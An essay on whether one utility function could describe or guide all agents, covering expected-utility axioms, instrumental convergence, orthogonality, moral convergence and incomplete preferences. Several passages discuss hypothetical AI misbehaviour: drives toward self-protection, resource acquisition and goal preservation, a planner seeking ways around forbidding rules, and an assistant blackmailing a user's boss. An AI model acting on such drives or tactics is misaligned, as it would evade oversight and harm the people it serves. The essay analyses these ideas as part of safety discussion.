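# Can one utility function serve every agent, and does a diversity of objectives make the long run safer?

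## What a utility function is, and what would make one universal

A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Economists use utility functions to describe consumers, philosophers to describe rational choice, and computer scientists to specify a program's goal. A universal utility function would be a single rule for all agents, human and artificial. Even if someone could define one, doing so might be unwise, because a world in which everyone pursues the same thing might come through an uncertain future worse than one in which agents want different things.

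An agent is anything that chooses among actions by considering their outcomes, such as a person, a firm or an AI system. An outcome is a way things could turn out, and a preference is a comparison between two outcomes. An agent that ranks two outcomes equally is indifferent between them. Many economists equate preferences with choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice, which means people can choose badly by their own standards.

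If an agent can rank a finite set of outcomes, with ties allowed, we can assign numbers to them so that better outcomes get higher numbers and tied outcomes get equal ones. These numbers are called ordinal because they show only the order of the outcomes, so 3, 2, 1 and 1000, 2, 1 represent the same ranking. They are enough for choosing between certain outcomes, but not between gambles. To weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely large one, the agent needs to know how much better one outcome is than another. Numbers that also measure these differences are called cardinal.

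### The four axioms

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive cardinal utilities from preferences alone. They imagined an agent who compares lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a known probability for each, and they set four conditions on the agent's preferences.

Completeness means that, for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. This is easy to accept when comparing investment portfolios, and harder when comparing, say, two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty.

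Transitivity means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. The usual defence of it is the money pump. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little to swap A for C, a little more to swap C for B, and a little more to swap B for A. She ends up with A again, but has made three payments.

Continuity means that if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. This implies that no outcome is so terrible that the agent would refuse every gamble containing it, however small the chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that many people who say they would accept no risk of death for ten dollars would still cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

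Independence means that a comparison between two lotteries should not depend on what they have in common. If A is at least as good as B, then a 40% chance of A with C otherwise is at least as good as a 40% chance of B with C otherwise. People break this axiom in a pattern that the French economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Suppose one of a hundred tickets will be drawn. The first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a lottery in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. The second choice is between a lottery in which 34 tickets pay $2,400 and one in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, with the rest paying nothing. Many people take the certain money in the first choice and the chance of $2,500 in the second. But the choices differ only in 66 of the tickets, which pay $2,400 in the first and nothing in the second, whichever option one takes. Decision theorists still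 disagree about whether people should change their choices or theorists should give up the axiom.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose probability-weighted average, called expected utility, ranks every lottery as the agent does. Their theorem assumes the probabilities are given, as they are in a casino but rarely elsewhere. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit has to estimate them herself. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a related theorem for such cases, in which the agent's preferences determine both the utilities and the probabilities.

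### A worked example

Suppose a woman prefers a new job (A) to her present job (B), and her present job to unemployment (C). She is indifferent between keeping her present job and taking a gamble with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C. If we set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, then u(B) must be 0.7, because that is the gamble's expected utility (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0).

The same method assigns utilities to gambles she hasn't been asked about, and this is roughly how the proof works. In a coin toss between B and C, independence lets her replace B with the gamble between A and C that she finds equally good. The coin toss then becomes a 35% chance of A and a 65% chance of C, so its expected utility is 0.35. Any lottery over the three outcomes can be reduced in this way to a gamble between A and C, and she prefers whichever lottery gives A the larger chance.

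The choice of 1 and 0 for the two ends was arbitrary. Multiplying every number by 10 and adding 5 gives a new function that describes the same woman. Squaring the original numbers also preserves the order of the three outcomes, but the result describes someone with different preferences between gambles.

| | u | 10u + 5 | u squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, new job | 1 | 15 | 1 |
| B, present job | 0.7 | 12 | 0.49 |
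| C, unemployment | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 70% chance of A, 30% chance of C | 0.7 | 12 | 0.7 |

The gamble matches B in the first two columns of numbers, as it should. In the third it beats B, so that column describes someone who would give up the present job for the gamble. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) restates the general rule that two cardinal functions for the same preferences can differ only by a positive multiplier and an added constant, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. The zero point and the size of the unit are conventions, but the ratios between gaps stay the same. In each of the first two columns, the gap from A to B is three sevenths of the gap from B to C.

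So we can't tell who cares more by comparing this woman's utilities with her neighbour's. The two may have identical preferences over every lottery, even if one longs for the new job and the other considers it only the least bad option. Adding up different people's utilities therefore requires a further convention, which the theorem does not supply.

The figure 0.7 records which gamble she would accept. It does not mean that her present job gives her 70% of some quantity of happiness. Quiggin (2002) notes in *Expected utility* that von Neumann and Morgenstern denied that the cardinal character of their function had any normative significance. On this theory, the function summarises preferences a person already has, so if she defends a choice by pointing to its higher utility, she is only repeating that she prefers it.

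### Why existence is cheap

Having a utility function can be less of an achievement than the theorem makes it sound, depending on what counts as an outcome. A clock that runs ten minutes slow has one if outcomes are whole histories, covering everything the clock displays and everything that happens around it. The function assigns 1 to each history in which the clock is always ten minutes behind and 0 to all the rest, and the clock maximises it perfectly. The same method works for a drunk's walk home. It takes a description of what the agent does in every circumstance and assigns 1 to the histories that match it and 0 to the rest.

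AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* notes that no record of behaviour could show that an AI system lacks a utility function, since the system might have one that rates that behaviour above all others. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) similarly notes that calling a policy "optimal" means nothing until someone names the objective, because one can always construct an objective that the policy optimises.

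The axioms also stop constraining the agent if an outcome is a whole history, because the action is then part of the outcome and two different actions can never lead to the same one. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) concludes that violating independence never stops the agent from deciding, since the axiom concerns what two lotteries share and the lotteries that different actions produce share nothing. The woman in the money pump can avoid violating transitivity by insisting that A-when-the-alternative-was-B is a different thing from A-when-the-alternative-was-C, so that her preferences no longer run in a circle. Formal work on idealised AI agents explicitly accepts this freedom. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lets the utility function range over all histories, finite or infinite. The condition it needs for a best policy to exist is a form of continuity,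 a technical condition that has no bearing on whether the function rewards anything sensible.

If outcomes can be described this freely, expected utility theory becomes "effectively vacuous" as a standard of rationality, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Some theorists embrace this result and use the theory to organise what we know about an agent's desires and beliefs, without judging whether the agent is rational. Others restrict which differences can make two outcomes distinct.

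Restricting the outcomes is more useful for gathering evidence, because an agent's choices can then fail to fit a utility function. Experimenters have done this with large language models by asking them to choose between fixed options. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested several families of models on the four axioms. Models that reason at length before they answer complied more often, and models without that step often broke even basic requirements. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that a single utility function fits the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utility functions to some of the pairwise choices of seven models, in four domains including animals and public policy, and used them to predict choices that had been held back. The predictions were right 94.4% of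 the time on average and at least 88.9% of the time for every pairing of model and domain. The clock's function, made up after the fact, cannot provide this kind of information. The result is limited, though, because the same paper reports a gap between these fitted utilities and how the models behave.

A commenter on the forum post *What are we assuming about utility functions?* tried three restrictions that might save the general claim by admitting only "reasonable" functions, and gave up on each. The function need not be simple, because human values are not simple. It need not be only about the present state of the world, because people also care about the past. And it need not be comprehensible, because an AI system that worked out what octopuses value might pursue something no human could follow.

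Researchers disagree about how much this matters for AI. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has argued that because any behaviour can count as coherent, coherence gives no reason to expect an advanced system to be goal-directed, that is, to act consistently to make certain favoured outcomes more likely. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that the arguments do imply a pressure in that direction. Both positions are compatible with Shah's logical premise, which is all that matters for defining a universal function. We learn almost nothing from the claim that all agents maximise utility unless we also know which outcomes the function ranks high, and by how much.

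### What "universal" can mean

Even a function with definite content can be universal in quite different senses, and people slide between them.

One sense of "universal" is a prediction that every agent, given enough time or intelligence, would come to share the same goal. We can test it by looking at what agents do want and how their wants change. *What are we assuming about utility functions?* discusses "coherent extrapolated volition", Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for what people would want after ideal reflection. It separates the hypothesis that one person's values would settle into some utility function from the much stronger hypothesis that everybody's would settle into roughly the same one. History gives some reason to doubt the stronger hypothesis. A commenter on the post passes on a medievalist's observation that early Protestants felt safe recommending the Bible without an authority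 to interpret it because they assumed that reasonable readers would agree on its meaning, which readers did not.

Calling a utility function "universal" can also be a way of recommending that designers, parents or legislators give it to every agent. A survey of what agents already want could not establish or refute that recommendation, which needs an argument about values. It also raises the practical worry of what happens if the chosen goal is slightly wrong and every agent has it.

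The function may instead be a scale for measuring agents, whatever their motives. A city can score every household by its carbon emissions whether or not any household cares about carbon, and a chess rating ranks even players who play only for fun. Such a scale needs a fixed zero and unit, or at least an agreed way to compare one agent's results with another's. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not determine any of these.

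One of these claims can be true when another is false. A goal that nobody holds by nature might still be the right one to build into machines, and a fair scoring scale might make a disastrous goal once agents start to pursue the score. In all three senses, though, a single function must assign the same number to the same outcome, whoever evaluates it. Two passengers who each want the last seat on a plane have opposite utility functions, even though both can describe their goal as "I get the seat."

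### Strategies and objectives

Diversity of objectives is different from diversity of strategies. An objective is what an agent is disposed to bring about for its own sake, whether or not anyone can write it as a utility function. A strategy is a way of pursuing an objective. Two laboratories that both want a malaria vaccine, one working with weakened parasites and the other with messenger RNA, share an objective but differ in strategy. If one wants the vaccine and the other wants the patent income, their objectives differ, even if they run the same experiments for some years.

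Behaviour alone is a poor guide to whether two agents have the same objective. They may act differently only because their beliefs or resources differ, or act alike because the same step serves two different objectives.

Even if every agent held the same utility function as its goal, their strategies could vary to any degree. Ten thousand agents with one goal can each try a different method, and some of those methods may still work if the world turns out differently from what most of the agents expected. But this variety doesn't protect them against a mistake in the goal itself, because every successful method then produces the same wrong result. An argument that variety helps survival therefore counts against a single objective only if it is about variety of objectives. Many familiar examples, from crop varieties to investment portfolios, are about variety of means.

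### The order of work

Anyone who wants to define a universal utility function, or judge a proposed one, can take the steps in this order.

1. Say what the function is for: a prediction about what agents will want, a goal to give them, or a scale for scoring them. The evidence that counts depends on the answer.
2. Look for a goal that agents already share. If there is one with enough content to guide choices, much of the remaining work disappears.
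3. If there is none, write down one set of values as a function, and check whether a single number can hold them.
4. Combine the values of many people, which means choosing a common scale for them and deciding what to do when they also disagree about the facts.
5. Test what happens if the result is somewhat wrong and capable agents pursue it hard.
6. Decide what to diversify. The test for error comes first because the case for varied objectives rests largely on how costly a mistake in a single one would be.
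7. Only then score agents, with the zero, the unit and the list of outcomes fixed in advance, so that nobody can do what the clock's admirer did and write the standard to fit the performance.

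## Looking for a goal that every agent already shares

If all capable agents already wanted the same thing, or would want it after enough thought, we could write that goal down as the universal function. People have suggested three such goals: survival and the resources it requires, evolutionary fitness, and whatever is morally right. To judge these suggestions, we have to distinguish an agent's objectives, which writers on this subject call final goals, from its instrumental goals, which it pursues only because they help it achieve something else.

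### Survival and resources

Whatever an agent wants to achieve over the next ten years, it is more likely to succeed if it survives, keeps the same goal and gains more resources. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro concluded that AI systems with very different goals would share certain "drives". A comment on *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), an exchange between Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran an AI safety institute, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, lists six things such systems will want: to improve themselves, to be rational, to preserve their utility functions, to prevent counterfeit utility (the signal of success without the success), to protect themselves, and to acquire resources and use them efficiently. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the general claim the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that sufficiently intelligent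 agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals. Some online writers went further and called the shared list "universal instrumental values" or "God's utility function".

But agents can share a description of a goal without sharing a utility function, like two passengers who each want the same seat. Suppose two farmers, Ana and Boris, draw on a reservoir that holds 10 units of water, and each wants all of it. The table gives scores for three ways of dividing the water.

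| Units for Ana and Boris | Ana's utility | Boris's utility | "Someone has it all" | Sum of the two utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 10 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| (0, 10) | 0 | 10 | 1 | 10 |

Both farmers would say "I want all the water", but they rank the outcomes in opposite order. We could get one function by rewording the goal so that it names nobody. Neither farmer holds that goal, though, since Ana cares a great deal whether she has all the water or none. Adding their utilities also gives one function, but it ranks every division equally, so it offers no guidance. If each extra unit mattered less than the one before, the sum would favour an even split. Even then, the function would be somebody's compromise between two goals, and neither farmer would have started with it.

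Even agents who aren't rivals can want the same resources for different purposes. A hospital and a casino both want money, but they would spend it on different buildings. An agent whose final goal was to have resources would have no reason to spend them. The Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, points out that an AI system accumulating power would stop as soon as it found a better way to reach its goal. One of Omohundro's drives, the drive to preserve one's own utility function, works against a common goal because it leads each agent to protect what makes it different from the others.

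Goertzel doubts that the convergence will happen at all. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), he accepts that certain subgoals would help with a "wide range" of final goals, but denies that many real agents will therefore pursue them. A wide range can still leave out most of the goals that people will give to machines. He thinks the inference assumes that something like natural selection will produce these agents, when careful engineering might produce them instead. Muehlhauser replies that the ability to plan is enough for convergence, because a planner looks for whatever steps serve its goal and will look for ways around any rule that forbids them. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that Bostrom's argument depends on what it means to "promote" a goal, and philosophers have more than one account of that. The dispute matters a great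 deal for the safety of AI systems but much less for a universal utility function, because agents could agree on every subgoal and still share no final goal.

### Evolutionary fitness

Fitness is one candidate for a goal that all life shares. Every living thing descends from ancestors that survived long enough to reproduce, so particular desires might just be ways of serving fitness.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, explains how selection gave organisms their goals, and his explanation suggests that fitness is not the goal they hold. He borrows the term "vicarious selector" from the psychologist Donald Campbell for an internal mechanism that rejects harmful options before natural selection eliminates the organism. For example, an animal that tastes bitterness spits out a poisonous berry that would otherwise have killed it. The animal acts on the taste, which can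 mislead it, as when a sweet fruit turns out to be poisonous. Fitness explains why the animal dislikes bitterness, but the animal isn't pursuing fitness, and even people who understand the theory of evolution may use contraception.

Even if organisms did aim at fitness, each would aim at its own. Heylighen says that, at the most basic level, an organism cares only about its own survival and that of its offspring, which puts any two organisms in the position of Ana and Boris. A commenter on *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* objects that evolution tends to produce large cooperative systems and that "arbitrary" goals tend not to evolve. That may well be true, but cooperation is often a way for agents with different objectives to each get more of what they want, and evolution could narrow the range of goals without giving every agent the same one.

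Selection can also act on wealth. The research organisation Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) considers whether patient altruists might come to own most of the world simply by saving more. Suppose two groups start equally rich and earn 5% a year, but one reinvests everything and the other spends half its returns. After a century the first group is about eleven times richer than the second and holds 92% of the total. But this process selects for patience, so a patient zealot, or someone saving to build shrines to himself, does just as well as an altruist. And if people settle the most important questions early, the gap in wealth will have little time to grow before they do.

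### Whether intelligence brings a goal with it

Moral truth is a more promising candidate, because it would apply to everyone whatever they wanted. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. If they are right, perhaps any clever enough mind would discover what is good and pursue it.

Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, which holds, with some caveats, that almost any level of intelligence (skill at achieving goals) can go with almost any final goal. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* gives an intuitive argument for it. Suppose an alien credibly offered us a million dollars for every paperclip we made. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could use the same reasoning.

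Armstrong thinks the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long, and an agent that needs twenty years to check what its goal is can't function. He therefore sets aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex to use. He then starts with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximises any reward signal it is given. No computer could run AIXI, so he imagines it designing a physically possible agent to pursue its goal. Anyone who denies the thesis must say that, for some goal, this design would fail, a rich human society would fail to build an agent with that goal in a million years of trying, and the society could not achieve the goal itself, however much it wanted to. Armstrong's list mainly shows how much a critic must accept, and a determined critic could accept all of it.

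Armstrong makes a weaker claim about AI systems that people could build. He argues that if we can build human-level AI at all, we can probably give it any goal that some human has had, and humans have included saints, serial killers and people who enjoyed public executions. He does not regard this argument as a proof, but he uses it to warn designers that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

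In his exchange with Muehlhauser, Goertzel argues that what is possible "in principle" is beside the point. He proposes an "Interdependency Thesis", which says that levels of intelligence and kinds of goals are highly correlated in the actual world. He thinks a superintelligence (a system far more capable than any human) would be very unlikely to keep a goal like turning every molecule into an image of Mickey Mouse, which he calls stupid and out of harmony with the cosmos. In the first part of the exchange, Muehlhauser answers that the goal is stupid only by Goertzel's standards. An agent with that goal would judge any replacement by how many images of Mickey Mouse it led to, and would reject it.

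Geraschenko (2016), in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, worries that people defend the thesis in a weak form that is true but useless, then apply it in a strong form that is useful but implausible. I think that's a fair warning about predictions, but the weak form is enough to reject a universal function, because "every capable agent has goal G" is false if a single capable agent could lack G. Someone who hopes only that the AI systems we are likely to build will share a goal can accept the weak form and argue about likelihoods, as Goertzel does.

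### Arguments and the minds that hear them

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, argues in *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, on the site Read the Sequences, that no argument would persuade every possible mind, so we can't count on arguing a mind out of a wrong goal. There are about two to the power of a trillion minds that we could specify in a trillion bits, and a claim about all of them has that many chances to be false. Suppose a transistor in one mind outputs +3 volts when the mind accepts an argument. We could build a nearly identical mind with a mechanism that switches the output to −3 volts at that moment. Nothing in the argument can prevent this, because whether an argument persuades a mind depends on how that mind processes it.

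Yudkowsky's example from probability shows that such minds needn't be broken. Someone draws four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. By Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one to the count of each colour, the chance that the next ball is red is (4 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 5/7. A mind with different initial assumptions about the barrel can follow the rules of probability just as faithfully and arrive at 2/7. According to Yudkowsky, removing all of a mind's assumptions would leave a rock rather than a neutral judge who could settle the matter.

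This argument doesn't refute moral realism, though some people cite it as if it did. *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* points out that it applies to mathematics and science as well. We could build a mind that rejects arithmetic, and nobody concludes from this that arithmetic is a matter of taste. A realist can say the same about ethics, but can't infer from the truth of a moral claim that every possible mind will accept it.

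A natural way to weaken the claim is to consider only minds that are good at getting what they want. Minds that reject arithmetic tend to fail at whatever they try, so competent minds tend to agree about arithmetic. Whether they also agree about ethics depends on whether a mind with bad final goals must be bad at something else.

Armstrong mentions Alan Gewirth, who argued that consistency alone requires every agent to respect the freedom and well-being of all others. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, starts instead from the practical problem that nobody can write out a complicated goal in full. Even "maximise paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, or clips too small to hold paper, so a superintelligence would have to learn what its final goal is. This leads to what Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. If the system changes its final goal for a reason, that reason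 seems to have been its real final goal all along. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and it has learned nothing. Petersen answers that the system can fill in a vague goal by making its beliefs and aims fit together, and that this standard of coherence is too formal to be a goal itself.

To show that coherence can rule out some goals, Petersen uses Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Bostrom responds that such a man might have an irrational goal and still be excellent at pursuing it. Petersen turns to the philosopher Sharon Street's version of the example, in which a woman called Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows that on Tuesday she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to plot against her future self, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. She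 is failing to preserve her goals over time, whereas Bostrom himself expects any superintelligence to preserve its goals.

So some final goals get in the way of their own pursuit, but that falls far short of showing that coherence leads to morality. An agent can decide whether staples count as paperclips without getting any closer to caring about people. Petersen cites Allan Gibbard's example of a coherent Caligula, who consistently wants to maximise suffering. Petersen accepts that coherence alone may not be enough, but holds that a superintelligence would also have certain beliefs which, together with coherence, would make it ethical.

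Anyone who expects every capable mind to share a moral goal must assume that there is a moral truth, that capable minds would find it, and that finding it would replace their earlier goals. A defender of orthogonality can grant the first two assumptions and reject the third, because orthogonality requires only that some capable mind could understand the moral truth and keep its earlier goals.

### A dissent about what goals are

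Both sides of this argument picture an agent as having a goal and, separately, the intelligence to pursue it. Heylighen thinks no real intelligence works like that. A chess player has about 30 possible moves on each of about 60 turns, so an exhaustive search would cover 30^60, or roughly 4 × 10^88, sequences. Outside chess, the possibilities are unlimited. Organisms cope because their values direct their attention, and their knowledge and values evolved together. On his account, large language models cope because they absorbed human values along with knowledge from their training texts. If you ask one to design a system that maximises paperclip production, he says, the probability that it will propose human flesh as a raw material is zero.

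If he is right, there is no shared utility function to find, because neither an organism nor a language model has a single utility function. Each has many partly conflicting values, and the situation determines which ones guide its behavior. He regards the conflict among them as a source of robustness.

Heylighen's description of living things is persuasive, but I doubt that it supports such a strong conclusion. Chess programs have one fixed goal and play superbly without searching every sequence of moves, so the size of the search doesn't prevent an agent from having a single goal. A utility function can also summarise an agent's choices without the agent calculating it, as the functions fitted to language models do. Heylighen also worries that an AI assistant trying to save its user's job might blackmail the user's boss, and he wants guardrails to prevent this. Yet absorbed human values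 should have filtered out that kind of instrumental step. His argument is better evidence of how some present systems acquire their preferences than of what goals an agent could have.

### Would human beings converge?

A universal utility function for people would need only human agreement. Forethought asks whether, in reasonably good conditions, most people with power would come to recognize what makes the future good and be motivated to bring it about. They would have to be motivated to pursue the good, whatever it turns out to be. Someone who helps the poor, but wouldn't change what she does if she learned that something else was better, doesn't count.

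One reason for optimism is that people already agree on a lot. Most worldviews value health, wealth and autonomy, and many moral disputes are about facts, as when two people disagree about legalising euthanasia because they expect different consequences. Forethought replies that these shared goods are valued largely as means to other ends. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter will both want people to be healthy. But with enough technology, the first might aim for a uniform bliss in which people have hardly any preferences left, which the second would consider a poor life. Some agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, after its president reported a revelation, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

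The essay also compares moral reflection to a walk. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres are still close together, but we can infer little from that about where they will be after a hundred miles. In the simplest version, each takes one-metre steps in random directions, and the average squared distance between them after n steps is 2n, so they are typically about 14 metres apart after 100 steps and 141 metres after 10,000. The comparison assumes that nothing pulls the walkers towards the same place, but a moral realist may believe that something does.

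Past progress is the other reason for hope. Slavery has lost its defenders, attitudes to women have improved, and even dictatorships pretend to be democracies. Forethought's first reply is that we judge history by the values it gave us, so it seems to have moved in the right direction. The trend could also be a single development that might have gone differently if, say, China had industrialised first. Its causes may not last, either. Liberal values may have spread because countries that trade with one another have reasons to conform, or because those values suit industrial economies, an advantage that would disappear once human labour has no economic value. And much past progress came about because the victims organised and protested. Chickens can't do that, and designers could build digital minds that never would.

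Better advice and greater wealth may not help. People can choose AI advisers that already share their outlook, as politicians do with human advisers. The essay estimates that the world's billionaires hold about $16 trillion, from which they could draw some $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that return.

Forethought's main argument is a dilemma. If moral realism is true, the correct view would probably strike most people as strange, even alien. People might learn it and not care, or prefer not to learn it if believing it would force them to care. If realism is false, there is no single correct view to converge on, and people who reflect carefully from different starting points will reach different conclusions. Even two committed utilitarians could disagree about which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most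 efficiently.

The second half of this argument seems stronger to me than the first, which relies on a guess about what the moral truth would be like. The essay also assumes that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the available value, so that small disagreements would lose a great deal of it. If a wider range of futures would do, partial agreement could be enough for a good one. Forethought itself puts more hope in trade between people whose views don't converge.

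A universal utility function requires more agreement than cooperation does. Forethought imagines two moral views that each list improvements to the world in order of priority. Both lists might begin with curing the easily curable diseases and then ending extreme poverty, and they might agree for a long way down before one view's best future rules out the other's. People who hold these views can work together on the early items without settling the later ones, but a utility function has to assign numbers to the futures they disagree about as well.

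## Writing one set of values as a single number

One number per outcome may not be enough to represent even one person's values, let alone a goal that everyone shares. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem guarantees a utility function only for someone who can compare every pair of options, and some pairs do not seem comparable.

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that values such as liberty, equality, justice and mercy have no common measure. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, takes Berlin to mean that there are no correct weights for these values to discover. Philosophers call such values incommensurable, although Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, notes that they have used the word for many loosely related ideas. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, two options are incommensurable when neither is better and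 they are not equally good.

### The small-improvement argument

Someone can think neither of two options better without finding them equally good. The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a person who could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist and who thinks neither career better. Suppose the law firm raises its offer by £1,000 a year. If she had found the careers exactly equal, the raise would make the legal career better in her eyes, just as one extra dollar settles a choice between two pots of ten dollars. Yet she may still not think the legal career better, in which case she did not find the two equal before the raise.

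No utility function u can describe her preferences among the legal career (A), the musical career (B) and the better-paid legal career (A+). She doesn't prefer either A or B to the other, so u(A) must equal u(B). She prefers A+ to A, so u(A+) must be higher than u(A) and therefore higher than u(B). But then she should prefer A+ to B, and she doesn't. More generally, according to *Why Not Subagents?*, a utility function can't fit an agent that prefers one option to another and has no ranking between either of them and some third option.

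Some philosophers reply that the careers do have an exact ranking, but she doesn't know it. Others, including John Broome, think the case shows only that "better" is vague. Just as it can be neither true nor false that someone is bald, it may be neither true nor false that one career is better than the other. Broome's main argument for this view depends on a principle about comparisons, and several philosophers have published counterexamples to that principle.

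Chang holds that two options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Her example compares Mozart with a series of sculptors, each slightly more creative than the last, that runs from a bad sculptor to Michelangelo. Mozart was clearly more creative than the bad sculptor, and Chang thinks that one small improvement can't make two very different artists incomparable if they were comparable before. Mozart must then be comparable with Michelangelo. Since neither was more creative than the other and they weren't equally creative, she concludes that they are on a par. Critics have asked whether this argument repeats the paradox of the heap, in which taking away one grain never seems to matter.

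These disagreements matter less to a designer writing an objective than they do in ethics. If the ranking exists but nobody knows it, the designer can't write it down. If "better" is vague, many functions are equally acceptable ways of making it precise. If the careers are on a par, no single function is correct.

### What a record of choices leaves out

She will have to choose a career anyway, and an observer will then see which one she picks. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) gives the example of someone who goes to Lisbon instead of Barcelona. The traveller may have preferred Lisbon all along, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it by thinking the choice over. The record is the same in all three cases, so an AI system trained on it can't learn which explanation is true.

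Researchers rarely deal with this problem. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI systems with human values. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 87% relied on utility maximisation, explicitly or implicitly. They selected the papers by following citations to four well-known works, most of which are about training on human feedback, so a high count for preferences was likely. This selection method doesn't explain the lack of definitions as easily.

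### Can a trader exploit the gaps?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves had doubts about completeness. The economists Karni and Vierø quote them as saying that it "may even in a way be more realistic" to allow for people who can't rank two options. People defend completeness with a money pump, as they do transitivity. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson develops one for completeness in his book *Money-Pump Arguments*.

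Suppose the woman holds the legal offer A. She can swap it for the musical career B, and then swap B for A−, the same legal job at £1,000 less. She has no preference between A and B, or between B and A−, so she may accept both swaps. She would then end up with A− when she could have kept A, even though she knew from the start which swaps were coming.

*There are no coherence theorems* replies that her preferences don't force her to make both swaps. She can follow a rule: never take an option worse than one she has already turned down. After giving up A for B, she then refuses A− and stays a clarinettist, which is no worse than being a lawyer.

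The post also proves that this rule never makes her act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what she will be offered, and she can work out in advance what she would do later. Suppose she can keep A or move on to a choice between B and C. She moves on only if at least one of B and C is no worse than A. If B is worse than A, the rule makes her take C, which would go against her preferences only if she preferred B to C. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, and she would not have moved on.

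Refusing every swap that she doesn't positively prefer would protect her from this pump, but it would also make her miss some gains. If someone offered her B for A and then A+ for B, she would refuse the first swap and never get the higher salary. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* therefore requires an agent to avoid forced losses and also never pass up a sure gain. The post tries to ensure this by having the agent choose among whole plans instead of single swaps. A commenter objects that this "frontloads all the trammelling". Trammelling occurs when an agent's earlier commitments fill in the gaps in its preferences until it acts as if there were no gaps.

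The objection has some force. Within one series of offers, a woman who sticks to a plan may be hard to tell from one with complete preferences. She is easier to recognise across different series, because she refuses A− if she has turned down A but may accept it if she was never offered A. A utility function defined only over careers can't predict both choices. One defined over whole histories could, but such a function also exists for a slow clock.

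The trading argument therefore doesn't show that a sensible agent must have complete preferences. In *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, Bradley (2015) states that rationality doesn't require them.

### Several functions in place of one

Utility functions can represent an agent's preferences even when those preferences are incomplete. In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann studied utility without the completeness axiom. A single function can still respect every preference the agent has, but it also ranks the pairs she leaves unranked, and different functions rank those pairs differently. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed that a set of utility functions can represent the unranked pairs too, if the agent's preferences satisfy the remaining axioms, with a suitable version of continuity. She finds one lottery at least as good as another exactly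 when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. If the functions disagree about which of two lotteries is better, she doesn't rank them.

Two functions are enough for the woman with two careers. One gives more weight to pay and the other to music, and both add one point for each extra £1,000.

| | Pay-minded function | Music-minded function |
|---|---|---|
| Law (A) | 6 | 3 |
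| Law with £1,000 more (A+) | 7 | 4 |
| Law with £3,000 more | 9 | 6 |
| Clarinet (B) | 4 | 5 |
| Clarinet with £1,000 more (B+) | 5 | 6 |

Both functions rank A+ above A, so she prefers A+. They disagree about how to rank A and B, and they still disagree about A+ and B, as the small-improvement argument requires. With a raise of £3,000, both functions rank law higher, so a large enough improvement ends the disagreement.

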